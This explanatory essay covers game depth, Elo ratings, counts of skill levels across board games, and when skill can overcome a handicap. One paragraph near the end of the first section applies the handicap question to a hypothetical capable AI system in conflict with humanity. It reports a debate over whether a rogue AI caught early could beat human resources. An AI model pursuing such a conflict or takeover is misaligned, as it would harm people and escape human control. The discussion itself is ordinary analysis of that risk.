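# Game depth, skill levels and the handicaps that skill can overcome

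## Skill levels, ratings and handicaps

A game's depth is how much room it leaves for differences in skill. One way to measure it is to count how many players can be lined up so that each reliably beats the next. The line is very short for tic-tac-toe, since two attentive adults will draw every time. It is long for chess, where someone who beats all their friends will lose nearly every game against a master, and the master will lose most games against the world champion.

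A handicap offsets a difference in skill between players. In chess the stronger player may start without a knight, a rook or the queen. In Go the weaker player may place extra stones on the board before play begins. Chess players call a handicap "odds", as in "rook odds", and odds were an ordinary part of the game in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when many people played for money. Masters of the period graded amateurs by the handicap they needed, so a person could be "a rook player" much as someone today is "a 1500 player". Grading players this way meant treating a rook as worth a fixed amount of skill, which modern ratings make it possible to measure.

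### The rating formula

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that most chess organisations use. The World Chess Federation, known as FIDE, adopted it in 1970, and Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, set out the theory at book length. Every player has a number, and only the difference between two players' numbers matters. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the formula for that player's expected score per game is

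E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. An expected score of 75% could mean three wins in four games, or two wins and two draws. The formula gives 50% when d = 0 and about 91%, which is odds of ten to one, when d = 400.

Turning the formula round gives the rating difference that goes with a known score:

d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

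A score of 60% is odds of 3 to 2. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, so the difference is about 70 points. A score of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, or about 191 points. Chess players usually round this to 200, which corresponds to a score of 76%.

*Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, explains the curve using a duel between a bowler and a batter. In each exchange, either side may do well or badly, and the duel continues until one does well and the other does badly. If the first player does well with probability p and the second with probability q, the odds that the first player wins the duel are p/(1 − p) divided by q/(1 − q). Taking logarithms turns this division into a subtraction, with one number for each player. These numbers are the players' ratings, expressed in different units. The 400 in the formula is a convention, chosen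 to suit the 200-point classes into which the US Chess Federation already sorted its members.

Rating differences add along a line of players, so the odds multiply. If Ann scores 60% against Bea, and Bea scores 60% against Cal, each has odds of 1.5 to 1. Ann's odds against Cal are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a score of 69%. Ten such steps give odds of about 58 to 1, a score of 98%.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, gives the constant K as 16 for masters and 32 for weak players. With K = 32, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal and 24 for beating an opponent rated 200 points higher.

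*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, by Berg, compared the formula with about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated at least 2000 and found it largely accurate. The formula ignores the advantage of moving first with the white pieces, which was worth about 35 points. When the rating gap is large, the weaker player does somewhat better than the formula predicts among humans, but worse than it predicts among chess engines (programs that play chess). The formula is therefore rougher across a gap of many hundreds of points than across a gap of one hundred, which matters for handicap games because the players are very unequal.

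Adding skill steps together may also not be valid at all. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo scores can misrepresent even some elementary games in which the players have a clear order from best to worst. The order may also be unclear, because players of about equal skill can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, when one style counters another. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) hypothesizes that such circles are common among middling players and become rare near the top. If so, a single ranking describes the best players well but is a simplification for weaker ones.

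### Skill chains and depth

A skill level is a step in strength large enough that the upper player beats the lower with a stated probability, usually 60%, which makes a level about 70 Elo points wide. A skill chain is a line of players in which each beats the next with at least that probability, and the depth of a game is the length of the longest skill chain in a stated set of players. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) use this definition in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*. They also show that, for games that fit the Elo formula and have players at every strength, depth can be calculated by dividing the difference between the highest and lowest ratings by 70.4, rounding down and adding one.

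In a club whose members are rated from 1000 to 2000, there are 14 full steps, so the longest chain has 15 players. László Mérő, a Hungarian author who popularised the idea of game depth in 1990, used 75% steps, which are 2.7 times as wide and would give the same club only five steps and a chain of six players. Published counts for real games differ partly because they use different thresholds, so a count means little unless its threshold is given.

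The words "in a stated set of players" matter just as much, as Cauwet and colleagues show with an artificial example. Each Go player in a group has a number and encodes it in the placement of the first stones. Each then reads the opponent's number and resigns if it is lower than their own. Player 1 therefore almost always beats player 2, player 2 almost always beats player 3, and so on. If the opening stones can carry b bits of information, the chain has 2^b players, none of whom needs to know anything about Go. Depth is therefore a useful measure over people who are trying to win, or over the engines on a rating list, but not over all conceivable players.

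Even with sensible players, a long chain need not reflect knowledge or thought. In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, one commenter pointed out that "whoever is taller wins" would have a depth of seven billion, given a good enough ruler. Depth is the number of distinguishable levels, and one has to examine the game itself to learn whether a more intelligent player could reach the higher ones.

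### Putting a handicap on the rating scale

A material handicap is a starting disadvantage in pieces, stones or other resources. Its rating value is the rating difference at which it makes a match even. If a player rated 2200 starts without one knight against a player rated 1500 and each scores half the points, the knight is worth 700 rating points in that pairing. The player rated 1500 is the break-even opponent for the player rated 2200 at that handicap.

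There is some reason to expect material and skill to convert in this way. According to the University at Buffalo notes, a lead in material translates into expected score along the same kind of curve as a lead in rating, so one can offset the other. The slope of the curve varies with the players' level, a complication discussed below.

Organisers can estimate a player's strength without finding an exactly even match. They calculate a performance rating, which is the rating that would be expected to produce the player's score against the opponents available. For example, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) records 31 games in which the engine Leela played without a rook against humans whose average rating was 2166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points and a performance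 rating of 2321. A human rated near 2321 would thus be roughly the break-even opponent for Leela without a rook.

The other quantity is headroom, the difference in strength between a given player and perfect play. Perfect play always reaches the best result that a player can force from the position. An adult at tic-tac-toe has no headroom. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* noted that such a person can draw against any AI in the world, because skill at picking good moves brings no further advantage past a low threshold.

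Nobody knows how strong perfect play is in most interesting games, so their headroom can only be estimated. An exception is Hex on small boards, where two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Programs can play it perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from three by three to nine by nine and measured their ratings down from perfect play, which was set at zero. Each time the board grew by one row and one column, the distance from random moves to perfect play grew by about 500 rating points. That adds about seven skill levels, where each level beats the one below it 60% of the time, even though the rules stay the same. Jones stresses that this distance is a property of the game, unlike the amount of computing a particular program needs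 to cross it.

### When skill can pay for a handicap

The claim to test is that a much stronger player can overcome a larger handicap in a game with more skill levels. Someone can overcome a given handicap only if the range of ratings above the weaker player is larger than the handicap's value in rating points at that player's level.

Suppose the weaker player is rated 1500 and the handicap is worth 700 points, or about ten levels. In a shallow game, where the strongest possible player would be rated 2000, nobody can be more than 500 points stronger than this player, so nobody can give the handicap and expect to break even. In a deeper game, where the strongest possible player would be rated 3000, the gap can reach 1,500 points, or about 21 levels, and anyone rated above 2200 can give the handicap and expect to come out ahead.

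| Stronger player's rating | Lead over the 1500 player | Lead left after the handicap | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 500 | −200 | 24% |
| 2200 | 700 | 0 | 50% |
| 2400 | 900 | 200 | 76% |
| 3000 | 1,500 | 800 | 99% |

Levels below the weaker player don't affect this calculation, so a game can be very deep overall and still leave little room above its experts. If the weaker player in the deeper game is rated 2600, the headroom shrinks to 400 points, and again no one can overcome the 700-point handicap.

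The example also makes the claim look safer than it is, because it keeps the handicap's value in rating points fixed while the ceiling rises. In rating points the claim is close to a truism, since 1,500 points of headroom will cover any handicap worth less than 1,500 points. But real handicaps are measured in knights, stones, money or soldiers. If a deeper game also made a knight worth 1,600 points at the weaker player's level, the stronger side would be no better off. So the claim also depends on a handicap's value in points rising more slowly than the headroom as games get deeper, which is an empirical question.

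Comparing the rating gap between two players with the rating value of a handicap gives only a first approximation. The value of a handicap depends on the players. A missing knight matters far more between masters than between children, who give away pieces all the time. The value also depends on how the stronger side plays. An engine that is designed to assume the best reply to every move will defend a lost position stubbornly but pass up traps that a human would fall into. A player who aims at the errors of a particular kind of opponent can get much more out of the same position, though a perfect opponent would punish the attempt. Perfect play can't show which moves give the best chances when a queen is missing, because every move presumably loses against the best replies. Skill may therefore overcome larger handicaps than ratings earned in even games suggest.

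The question has drawn attention outside the games world because of worries about artificial intelligence. A very capable AI system in conflict with people might begin with far fewer resources than they have. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity in such a fight to an amateur facing a grandmaster, who cannot expect to win. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* answers that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster, and that a rogue system caught early might face the combined militaries of the world while still depending on humans for its electricity and servers. Both sides are guessing how far ability in such a contest can rise above the human level, and how much of that advantage would be cancelled by a shortage of money, machines and allies.

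## Counting the skill levels of games, from tic-tac-toe to Go

Board games are the easiest place to see how far ability can rise, because so many players have ratings. The best-known count comes from Bill Robertie, twice world backgammon champion, who wanted to compare the skill in different games without having to say what share of a result is luck, which he thought nobody could work out. The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014), a slightly modified reprint of his article, describes the method. Robertie starts with the best player in the world, finds someone whom that player beats 75% of the time, then someone whom the second player beats 75% of the time, and continues down to an absolute beginner. The number of steps is the game's "complexity number".

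A 75% step in chess is about 200 rating points, and Robertie put the champion at about 2800 and a complete beginner near zero, which gives chess 14 levels. His other figures are rougher. He called his 8 for backgammon an intelligent guess, and he gave Go 40 but said he had real experience only of chess, backgammon and no-limit hold'em poker. The number of levels also depends on how long a contest lasts, since a longer one gives the better player more chances to pull ahead. Robertie therefore compared a tournament chess game, which lasts four or five hours, with a 25-point backgammon match of about the same length. A single backgammon game lasts a few minutes and would give a much lower number.

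Other writers have stated Robertie's threshold less precisely. Bray (1995), in *Backgammon*, a newspaper column that repeated Robertie's table, put each step at 70 to 75%. A 70% step is only 147 points wide, so the same chess ratings would give 19 steps. Later papers date Robertie's article to 1980, but it appeared in the second volume of *Inside Backgammon*, a magazine he co-edited from 1991 to 1998 according to the Gammon Press, so the early 1990s are more likely. If so, Mérő's 1990 version may be older.

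### Lower bounds at 60%

Cauwet and colleagues adopted Robertie's idea but defined depth with 60% steps. They also proposed a continuous version that can be used to measure small differences. They call it playing-level complexity and define it as the rating gap between the best and the worst player in the set. They ran the same programs on Chinese Dark Chess, in which the pieces start face down, and found a gap of 271 points on the normal board and 324 on a board twice the size. Dividing by 70.4 points, the width of a 60% step, gives 3.8 levels for the normal board and 4.6 for the larger one.

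Their estimates for well-known games are lower bounds.

| Game | Robertie, steps of 75% | Cauwet and colleagues, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Go, full board (19×19) | 40 | 40 |
| Chess | 14 | 16 |
| Go, small board (9×9) | – | 14 |
| Chinese chess | – | 14 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | – | 11 |
| Checkers | 8 | 8 |
| Backgammon | 8 | 4 |
| Poker | 8 | 1 |

Some of these bounds are very loose. Cauwet and colleagues give small-board Go a depth of 14, based on a server where ratings span about 2,200 points from random play to the best program, but their own formula gives 32. They drew partly on Robertie's article for the table and seem not to have converted his 75% steps into 60% ones. The poker figure comes from posts on a mailing list.

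The estimate for full-board Go has more behind it. S. Ravera worked it out from the database of the European Go Federation and posted it to a French Go mailing list. Go players hold grades, which run from 20 or 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 9 dan. In the European system each grade is 100 points wide, and the list runs from 100 points for beginners to 2900 for 9 dan. These are not Elo points, because the same gap means more between strong players than between weak ones:

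| Grades | European points needed to win 75% |
|---|---|
| 20 kyu to 6 kyu | 400 |
| 5 kyu to 3 kyu | 300 |
| 2 kyu to 3 dan | 200 |
| 4 dan to 6 dan | 100 |

Ravera started at 20 kyu and climbed in 75% steps to 16, 12, 8, 4 and 1 kyu, then to 2 and 4 dan, and then one grade at a time to 9 dan, which makes 13 classes of player. Cauwet and colleagues multiplied 13 by 2.7 to convert from 75% to 60% steps and got 35 levels. But 13 classes have only 12 gaps between them, which gives a chain of about 33 levels. Cauwet and colleagues thought 35 was probably too low because Ravera had used only whole grades, and they got 40 with ratings from another list.

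Robertie had also suggested 40 steps for Go, but the match is a coincidence. In Robertie's count, a player one step up wins 75% of games, and 40 such steps equal about 108 steps of 60%. Measured in 75% steps, Robertie's estimate for Go is 40 and Ravera's is 12.

### Recounting chess

The chess figure is easy to recompute. Suppose the weakest player in the set is rated 800, a casual player who knows the rules, and the strongest is rated 2850, about the level of the best humans. The gap of 2,050 points holds 29 steps of 60%, so the chain has 30 players. If the set includes engines rated up to 3500, the chain has 39. Wider steps shorten it:

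| Step | Humans, 800 to 2850 | With engines, 800 to 3500 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (70 points) | 30 players | 39 players |
| 75% (191 points) | 11 players | 15 players |
| 85% (300 points) | 7 players | 10 players |

The last column shows why some people say chess has nine or ten levels and others say nearly forty, even though they may agree about the ratings.

If each level means winning 60% of games against the level below, human chess has about 30 levels and human Go about 33, far from Robertie's 14 and 40. Go may still be the deeper game, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty about where to begin counting. Go players including HermanHiddema, palapiku and hyperpape argued about this online in *Playing other abstract board games?*. The European list stops at 20 kyu, while American grades continue past 30 kyu, which hyperpape put at roughly minus 1000 on the European scale. If a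 400-point lead still means winning 75% of games that far down, including these beginners adds about seven levels to Go. Starting chess at a rating of 300 instead of 800 also adds seven levels. Another participant used steps of about 65% and counted 26 levels for chess and 58 for Go, then looked up the European rating formula and cut the Go figure to 48, or 40 on a different assumption about the ends of the scale.

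Including engines adds another problem, because human and engine ratings mostly come from separate groups of players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) points out that an Elo rating is valid only within the pool that produced it. Engine ratings also depend on the hardware, the version and the thinking time. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) warns of this for Stockfish, a leading chess engine whose 21 skill settings run from about 1,320 to at least 3,200. The two lowest settings are 148 points apart, but from setting 5 to setting 20 the average gap between neighbouring settings is only about 66.

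At a low setting, Stockfish still looks far ahead but more often picks inferior moves from its list of candidates. The settings span about 1,880 rating points, enough for 27 players, each scoring 60% against the next one down, so a single program can supply most of a chess chain by making mistakes at different rates. Climbing many levels may therefore depend as much on making fewer mistakes as on finding new ideas.

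### A hundred thousand levels of tic-tac-toe

Counts of skill levels among real players depend on who happens to play, so computer scientists have tried counting over every possible way of playing instead. In *A New Algorithm for Generating Equilibria in Massive Zero-Sum Games*, Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch (2007) started with a line of Go players in which each beats everyone further back at least 75% of the time, an idea they credited to Mérő and a co-author. They then replaced the players with strategies, which are complete plans for every position that could arise. A game's "range of skill" is the length of the longest list in which each strategy beats all the earlier ones by more than a chosen margin. They used this number to put an upper limit on how long their algorithm could take to find near-equilibrium play in poker, meaning play that even the best possible replies can exploit only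 slightly. They expected most natural games to have a fairly small range.

*On Range of Skill* (Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, 2008) showed that tic-tac-toe has a range of skill between 104,615 and 131,840, even when each strategy must win every game against all the lower ones, regardless of who moves first.

The upper figure comes from having each strategy play itself and recording the sequence of moves. If two strategies produce the same sequence, they will also produce it when they play each other, whichever moves first. The same side of the board then wins both games, so neither strategy can win both. Each strategy in the chain therefore needs its own sequence. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible sequences, and 131,840 remain after removing some duplicates and the parts of the game in which a win is no longer possible for both sides.

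To get the lower figure, Hansen and colleagues put the possible endings in order and made one player for each. Each player steers towards its own ending. It tries to win if the opponent steers towards endings lower in the order, and to lose if the opponent steers towards higher ones. The players' moves therefore reveal their ranks, and the lower-ranked player loses on purpose. Some endings don't work for this, but 104,615 do, and none of the resulting players would ever beat an attentive adult.

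Cauwet and colleagues used the same trick for Go, where players encode a number in their opening stones and the one with the higher number resigns. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* reports that two Go players can each send at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled, which is enough to distinguish 2^1000 players. These players can agree on any pattern of results. They can form a chain of 2^1000 levels, or change one result so that the bottom player beats the top one, which turns the chain into a circle. Since the same signals can produce either pattern, the length of the chain is not evidence of skill at Go.

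The formal count was a poor guide even for its original purpose, estimating how many rounds the algorithm would need. In the simplified version of limit hold'em that Zinkevich and colleagues studied, Hansen and colleagues found a chain of at least 1,471 strategies that ignore the cards and use only the betting. At the finer margin that the poker program needed, the range of skill is at least 294,000, but the algorithm finished in 298 rounds.

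### Which players, and which kind of skill

Counting only people who are trying to win excludes coded signals, because nobody who wants to win at Go would resign on reading a number. The game in which the taller person wins remains, since everyone in it may be trying to win. Cauwet and colleagues give similar examples, such as games won by whoever was born first or has the longest right foot. In the Go players' discussion, palapiku proposed a game in which everyone receives a random number at birth and a computer picks winners according to the ratio of the numbers.

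The obvious fix is to count only levels that a player can reach by making better decisions. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (Browne, 2018) similarly describes strategic depth as the number and complexity of the strategies that players can learn. On this view, a good game has some strategies that newcomers see at once and harder ones that they learn with practice. Multiplying huge numbers in one's head is a borderline case. As hyperpape observed, a contest in it would probably have a wider spread of ratings than chess or Go, but the task is somewhat formulaic. For the question of handicaps, mental multiplication should count because, unlike height, it can improve with intelligence, and someone who calculates much faster could give an opponent a long head start and still win.

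An objection from palapiku that is harder to answer is that the best humans are still far from perfect play at both chess and Go. A count from beginner to champion may therefore measure how much people can learn about board games and miss any depth beyond human reach. That missing depth matters most for a handicap given to an expert. Including engines adds levels above the champion but doesn't show how far the engines are from perfect play.

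The choice of people can also reverse the order of games. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, note that the distance from best to worst tends to grow as more people join the sample, so they measured the distance between a typical pair of competitors, in steps of 73%. Online chess players were 1.2 levels apart, international football teams 1.7, and a group of captive hyenas, judged by their dominance contests, about 100. These figures don't mean that chess is simpler than football. Jerdee and Newman suggest that people, unlike hyenas, arrange games between fairly equal opponents. They therefore call their measure "depth of competition" and avoid treating it as a property of the game alone.

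### Circles of players

A chain also measures skill only if the players can be ranked, which is impossible when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cauwet and colleagues' definition requires each player to beat only the next one down, so three players who always choose rock, scissors and paper respectively form a chain of three despite having no difference in skill. A larger circle of this kind would give a longer chain.

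*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, by researchers at DeepMind, examined how common such circles are at different strengths. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 artificial players by varying how far a search program looked ahead or how many trial games it ran, and by changing its random choices. Some of these programs tried to lose. From the results they picked out a top group, a mixture of players that no other player could beat on average. They removed this group, found the next one the same way, and continued to the bottom. A large group means that many styles of about equal merit counter one another.

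The groups were small at the top, large in the middle and small again at the bottom, like the spinning top in the title. Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board were among the games with this shape. The middle is probably wide because mid-level players have particular weaknesses that some opponents of similar strength happen to be good at attacking. Players remove these weaknesses as they improve, and in a game like chess nobody can beat a perfect player, so style matters less towards the top. The groups at the bottom are small because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

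Several games devised for the study of game theory lacked this shape, including the Elo game, which has no cycles, the Disc game, which is full of them, and Blotto. In Blotto, two players divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so the best play is to vary at random. The groups of strategies in Blotto kept growing towards the highest skill levels.

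Artificial players might not resemble people, so Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in over a billion human chess games played online. They found it, with the most circles at ratings between 1300 and 1700. But each "player" in their analysis is a band of ratings, and a circle means that the average results of three bands form a loop, so the finding reveals little about the styles of individuals. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in Chinese chess. If the pattern is general, a count of levels is most trustworthy near the top of a game, where an expert would need extra skill to overcome a handicap.

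### Making the counts comparable

A fair comparison between two games would use the same threshold and contests of similar length for both. It would also require each player in the chain to beat everyone below, as Zinkevich and colleagues do, so that loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A can't lengthen the chain. Both games would need plenty of players at every strength. Cauwet and colleagues estimated the gap between the strongest and weakest players in two ways, by adding up the steps between neighbours and by using a direct match between the two. The results differed, and the researchers trusted the sum of small steps more.

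The scale also needs a defined top and bottom. Jones could set the top for Hex because a program plays perfectly on small boards. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) did something similar for Connect Four by playing trained programs against a perfect solver, though ratings from those games alone were unreliable for programs far below perfect play. Chess and full-board Go have no perfect player to set the top. Random play is a convenient bottom, but it adds levels that any human passes within minutes of learning the rules, so people who have just had their first lesson would be a better one.

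Researchers can also have the same players play several games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) does this with AI models and rates each one separately in each game. *SocialGym* (2026) compared 45 pairs of language models and distinguished the models in 37 pairs in games of open-ended length, but in only 10 pairs in single-round games. Even with the same players in every game, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding near-copies of one player can distort Elo ratings, and therefore any count of skill levels based on rating differences.

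Cauwet and colleagues had a different difficulty with Killall-Go, a variant in which White wins by keeping even one stone alive. They compared 15 versions of one Go program that differed only in how many trial games they ran before each move. On a small board, their ratings spanned 349 points (5 levels) at ordinary Go and 1,382 points (20 levels) at Killall-Go with a four-stone handicap. Much of the difference came from a few places where one version happened to crush the version just below it. A comparison using only two versions of another program showed hardly any difference between the games.

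## Ten-game chess matches: how repeated decisions lengthen the skill chain

Robertie compared games over contests of similar length, because a longer contest favours the better player. The forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* illustrates this with an invented game called deca-chess, in which two players play ten games of chess and whoever wins more of them wins the match. Deca-chess has a longer skill chain than chess but requires no extra knowledge or strategy.

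### From one game to ten

Suppose Ann wins 60% of her games against Bea, no game ends in a draw, and each result is independent of the others. Ann wins a best-of-nine match if she wins at least five games, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k games she wins. The sum is 73%. Deca-chess gives the same figure if a 5–5 tie counts as half a win, since Ann wins outright 63% of the time and ties 20% of the time. On the Elo scale, a score of 73% is a lead of 176 points, or 2.5 times the 70 points between Ann and Bea in single games.

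The chain grows by about the same factor because neighbours can be closer in rating. A player with a 29-point lead wins 54% of single games and 60% of best-of-nine matches. A chain from a casual player rated 800 to a champion rated 2850 can therefore hold 30 players in single games and 72 in best-of-nine matches.

In longer matches, Ann's edge grows with the square root of the number of games. If her chance of winning one game is ½ + e, she can expect to win n/2 + ne of n games. The typical size of the luck (the standard deviation) is about √n/2 wins, so her expected surplus of ne wins is 2e√n standard deviations. A bell curve has a height of about 0.4 near its centre, so her chance of winning the match is roughly ½ + 0.8e√n, which makes her edge about 0.8√n times what it was in a single game.

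| Games in the match | Score of a player who wins 60% of games | Equivalent rating lead | Multiple of the single-game lead | 0.8√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 106 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 73% | 176 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 85% | 296 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Draws strengthen the effect because they reduce the luck in each game. If Ann still scores 60% per game but half the games are draws, her score for the ten-game match as a whole rises to about 82%.

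One commenter on the post suggested ranking games by rating points per unit of time. Dividing by the hours played would overcorrect, because ten games take ten times as long but make the chain only 2.5 times as long. The divisor would have to be roughly the square root of the time. Another commenter doubted that ten games in a row are the same activity as one, since players would have to pace themselves. Deca-chess may therefore reward stamina as well as skill at chess.

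A longer match doesn't always help the side giving a handicap. If Ann plays every game without a knight and this makes each game even, a ten-game match is even too. Adding games pushes match scores further from 50% in whichever direction they already lean, so the handicap still evens the match against the same opponent. A longer match does help Ann overcome a handicap that applies only once. Suppose she scores 60% per game and Bea starts the match with a two-point lead. Over ten games, Ann's skill roughly cancels the lead, and her expected match score is 51%. Over forty games, it is 83%.

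### Two models of a single game

A missing knight is a handicap imposed once, at the start of a long series of moves. Whether the stronger player can gradually overcome it in the same way depends on how those moves together determine the result. In a sample of 76,562 games, *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* found an average length of about 39 moves per player. About eight of these were standard opening moves, leaving each player about 31 decisions.

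In one model, each decision is a small contest, and the player who wins more of them wins the game. A player could then win 60% of games by winning just over 52% of the moves. If each game lasted a single move, the chain of 39 players from a casual player to the best engines would shrink to about nine. Most of the depth of chess would come from repetition, and an observer could learn very little from one move about who was stronger.

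In the other model, every move is a chance to blunder, and moves do not differ in any other way. A player who avoids serious errors on 99% of moves gets through 40 moves without one 67% of the time, since 0.99^40 = 0.67. At 98%, the figure is 45%. The more careful player is therefore the only one with a clean game 37% of the time, and the other player 15% of the time. If a clean game always beats a flawed one and the players otherwise have equal chances, they split the remaining 48% equally, and the more careful player scores 61%. Although the two players would look identical on nearly every move, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is worth about one skill level.

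### Worst moves and average moves

Tord Romstad, one of the original developers of Stockfish, said in a lecture that practical strength depends mainly on a player's worst moves rather than the best or average ones. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* page records this as his "Worst Moves Observation". It is a rule of thumb, but studies of actual games give it some support.

Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, used Stockfish to measure how much better the best move is than the second best. The gap is typically around 10 centipawns, or a tenth of a pawn, but it occasionally exceeds 100 and can reach about 1,000. Even after Barthelemy excluded routine exchanges of pieces, large gaps were far more common than they would be under a bell curve. In a 2023 world championship game, Ding Liren played a move worth −65 centipawns when the best move was worth +19 and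 the second best −58.

Winners handle such positions better than losers. Chacoma and Billoni (2024), in *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players*, examined 3,000 games from world and European championships and selected positions where the gap was above average. After the opening, the eventual winners found the best move in over 90% of these positions, and the losers did so less often. Some of this difference comes from grouping players by result, because missing a crucial move makes a player more likely to lose.

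The way an advantage develops during a game fits parts of both models. Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues (2013), in *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning*, tracked the advantage through 73,444 high-level games. It spread faster than the random walk that many small, independent gains by equal players would produce, with more extreme values than a bell curve would give. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that differences in skill are part of the reason, since a better player's moves keep pushing the advantage the same way, as in the model of small edges. But long games that ended in a win looked much like draws until the last few moves, when the advantage swung sharply, which is closer to the blunder model.

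Tactical mistakes may decide fewer games as players get stronger. Hakulinen, in *Numerot's Sessions #2*, quotes figures from the puzzle book *The Woodpecker Method*, based on a random sample of games. Tactical mistakes that lost a roughly balanced position decided 72% of games between players rated 1800 to 2000, but 42% at 2500 and above. The 42% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 19 games.

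Blunder rates alone explain too little of the rating scale. Doliner (2015), in *Grandmaster blunders*, ran the engine Crafty over 4.9 million moves and counted those at least two pawns worse than the best available. They made up 1.37% of all moves and 1.07% of moves by players rated above 2500. In the fitted trend, the blunder rate halved for every 600 rating points gained. In the simple blunder model, halving the rate gives a score of about 60%, but a 600-point lead should give 97%. Something else must account for most of the difference, perhaps smaller errors or the pressure that strong players put on their opponents. The count itself may also be wrong, since readers objected that Crafty was weak and that many of the "blunders" it found came when the game was already won or lost and the move hardly mattered.

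*Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves* found that the average loss per move and the chance of a major mistake both fall steadily as ratings rise, so the link between average loss and rating doesn't settle the question. An average also doesn't show how the losses arose. *How many mistakes do Grandmaster chess players make?* points out that a player can reach the same average by losing the queen at once and then dragging out the game, or by playing excellently throughout.

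Both patterns appear in games at the highest level. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* contrasts two defeats using averages that give large errors more or less weight. Wei Yi made two big mistakes against Fabiano Caruana in the 2026 Candidates tournament and resigned on move 19. Gukesh Dommaraju lost the twelfth game of the 2024 world championship to Ding through several inaccuracies, none large. Giving large errors more weight makes Wei's game look worse and Gukesh's look better. A direct test of the two models would check, across many pairs of players, whether their worst moves or their average moves in past games better predict the results of their next games.

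### When small edges add up

Every win in a ten-game match counts toward the final score. Within a single game, however, further good moves add little once one side is far ahead, and the other side has few chances left to recover. The chess site Lichess converts engine evaluations into winning chances with a formula based on results from players rated 2300. By this formula, losing 300 centipawns in a level position cuts a player's chances from 50% to 25%, while dropping from a lead of 1,000 centipawns to 700 cuts them only from about 98% to 93%.

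More moves also stop helping the more careful player if the first serious error decides the game. When one player errs half as often as the opponent, the opponent is twice as likely to err first, so the more careful player's odds of winning can't exceed two to one, however long the game. That caps the score at 67%, a lead of 120 rating points. If players could recover from their errors and whoever made fewer won, the more careful player's advantage would keep growing with the length of the game.

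The square-root rule also assumes that errors are independent, but they are only partly so. If the results of games in a match had a correlation of 0.2, ten games would count as only 3.6 independent ones, and a match of any length would count as no more than five. Within a game, errors cluster where the position is hard. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied 24.6 million decisions from fast online games and 880,000 from international tournaments, all in positions with six or fewer pieces, for which computers have worked out perfect play. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock.

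Both players can go wrong at the same moment. In the sixth game of their 2014 world championship match, Magnus Carlsen made a two-pawn blunder and Viswanathan Anand immediately answered with another. Doliner calculated that this should happen about once in 10,000 pairs of moves at their level if the players' errors were independent. It would be less of a coincidence if both players had misjudged the same feature of the position.

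The side that is ahead can also try to shorten the rest of the game. In chess, a player with an extra knight can exchange pieces until few decisions remain, and a Go player with a lead can choose safe moves over complicated ones. The weaker player may not manage this well, but each successful simplification leaves the stronger player fewer decisions in which to overcome the handicap.

### Would a handicap count for less in Go?

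If repetition helps the stronger player, a starting advantage should be worth less to the weaker player in Go than in chess. Go games last longer and the board has 361 points, compared with 64 squares in chess, so the stronger player has more time and more places to recover. They gain a little from each slightly better move and each mistake they punish, until these gains outweigh the handicap. In the model of small edges, a player with 100 moves to recover a fixed deficit needs to gain only 40% as much per move as a player with 40 moves.

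Part of the prediction is that a larger board leaves more room for skill, as it did in Hex and Chinese Dark Chess. Cauwet and colleagues found the same in NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal. The ratings of the same seven programs spanned 186 points on a five-by-five board and 263 on a six-by-six board. These results don't measure the value of a handicap, which could also rise on a larger board.

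An experiment could put the same program on both sides, handicap one copy, and give that copy more thinking time until the match became even. To compare chess with Go, the researchers would first choose a missing piece and a number of handicap stones that lower a program's expected score against an equal opponent by the same amount. The Go program should then need a smaller increase in thinking time to get back to 50%. Both programs would need training on handicap games, because ordinary chess engines are trained on few games that start with a piece missing.

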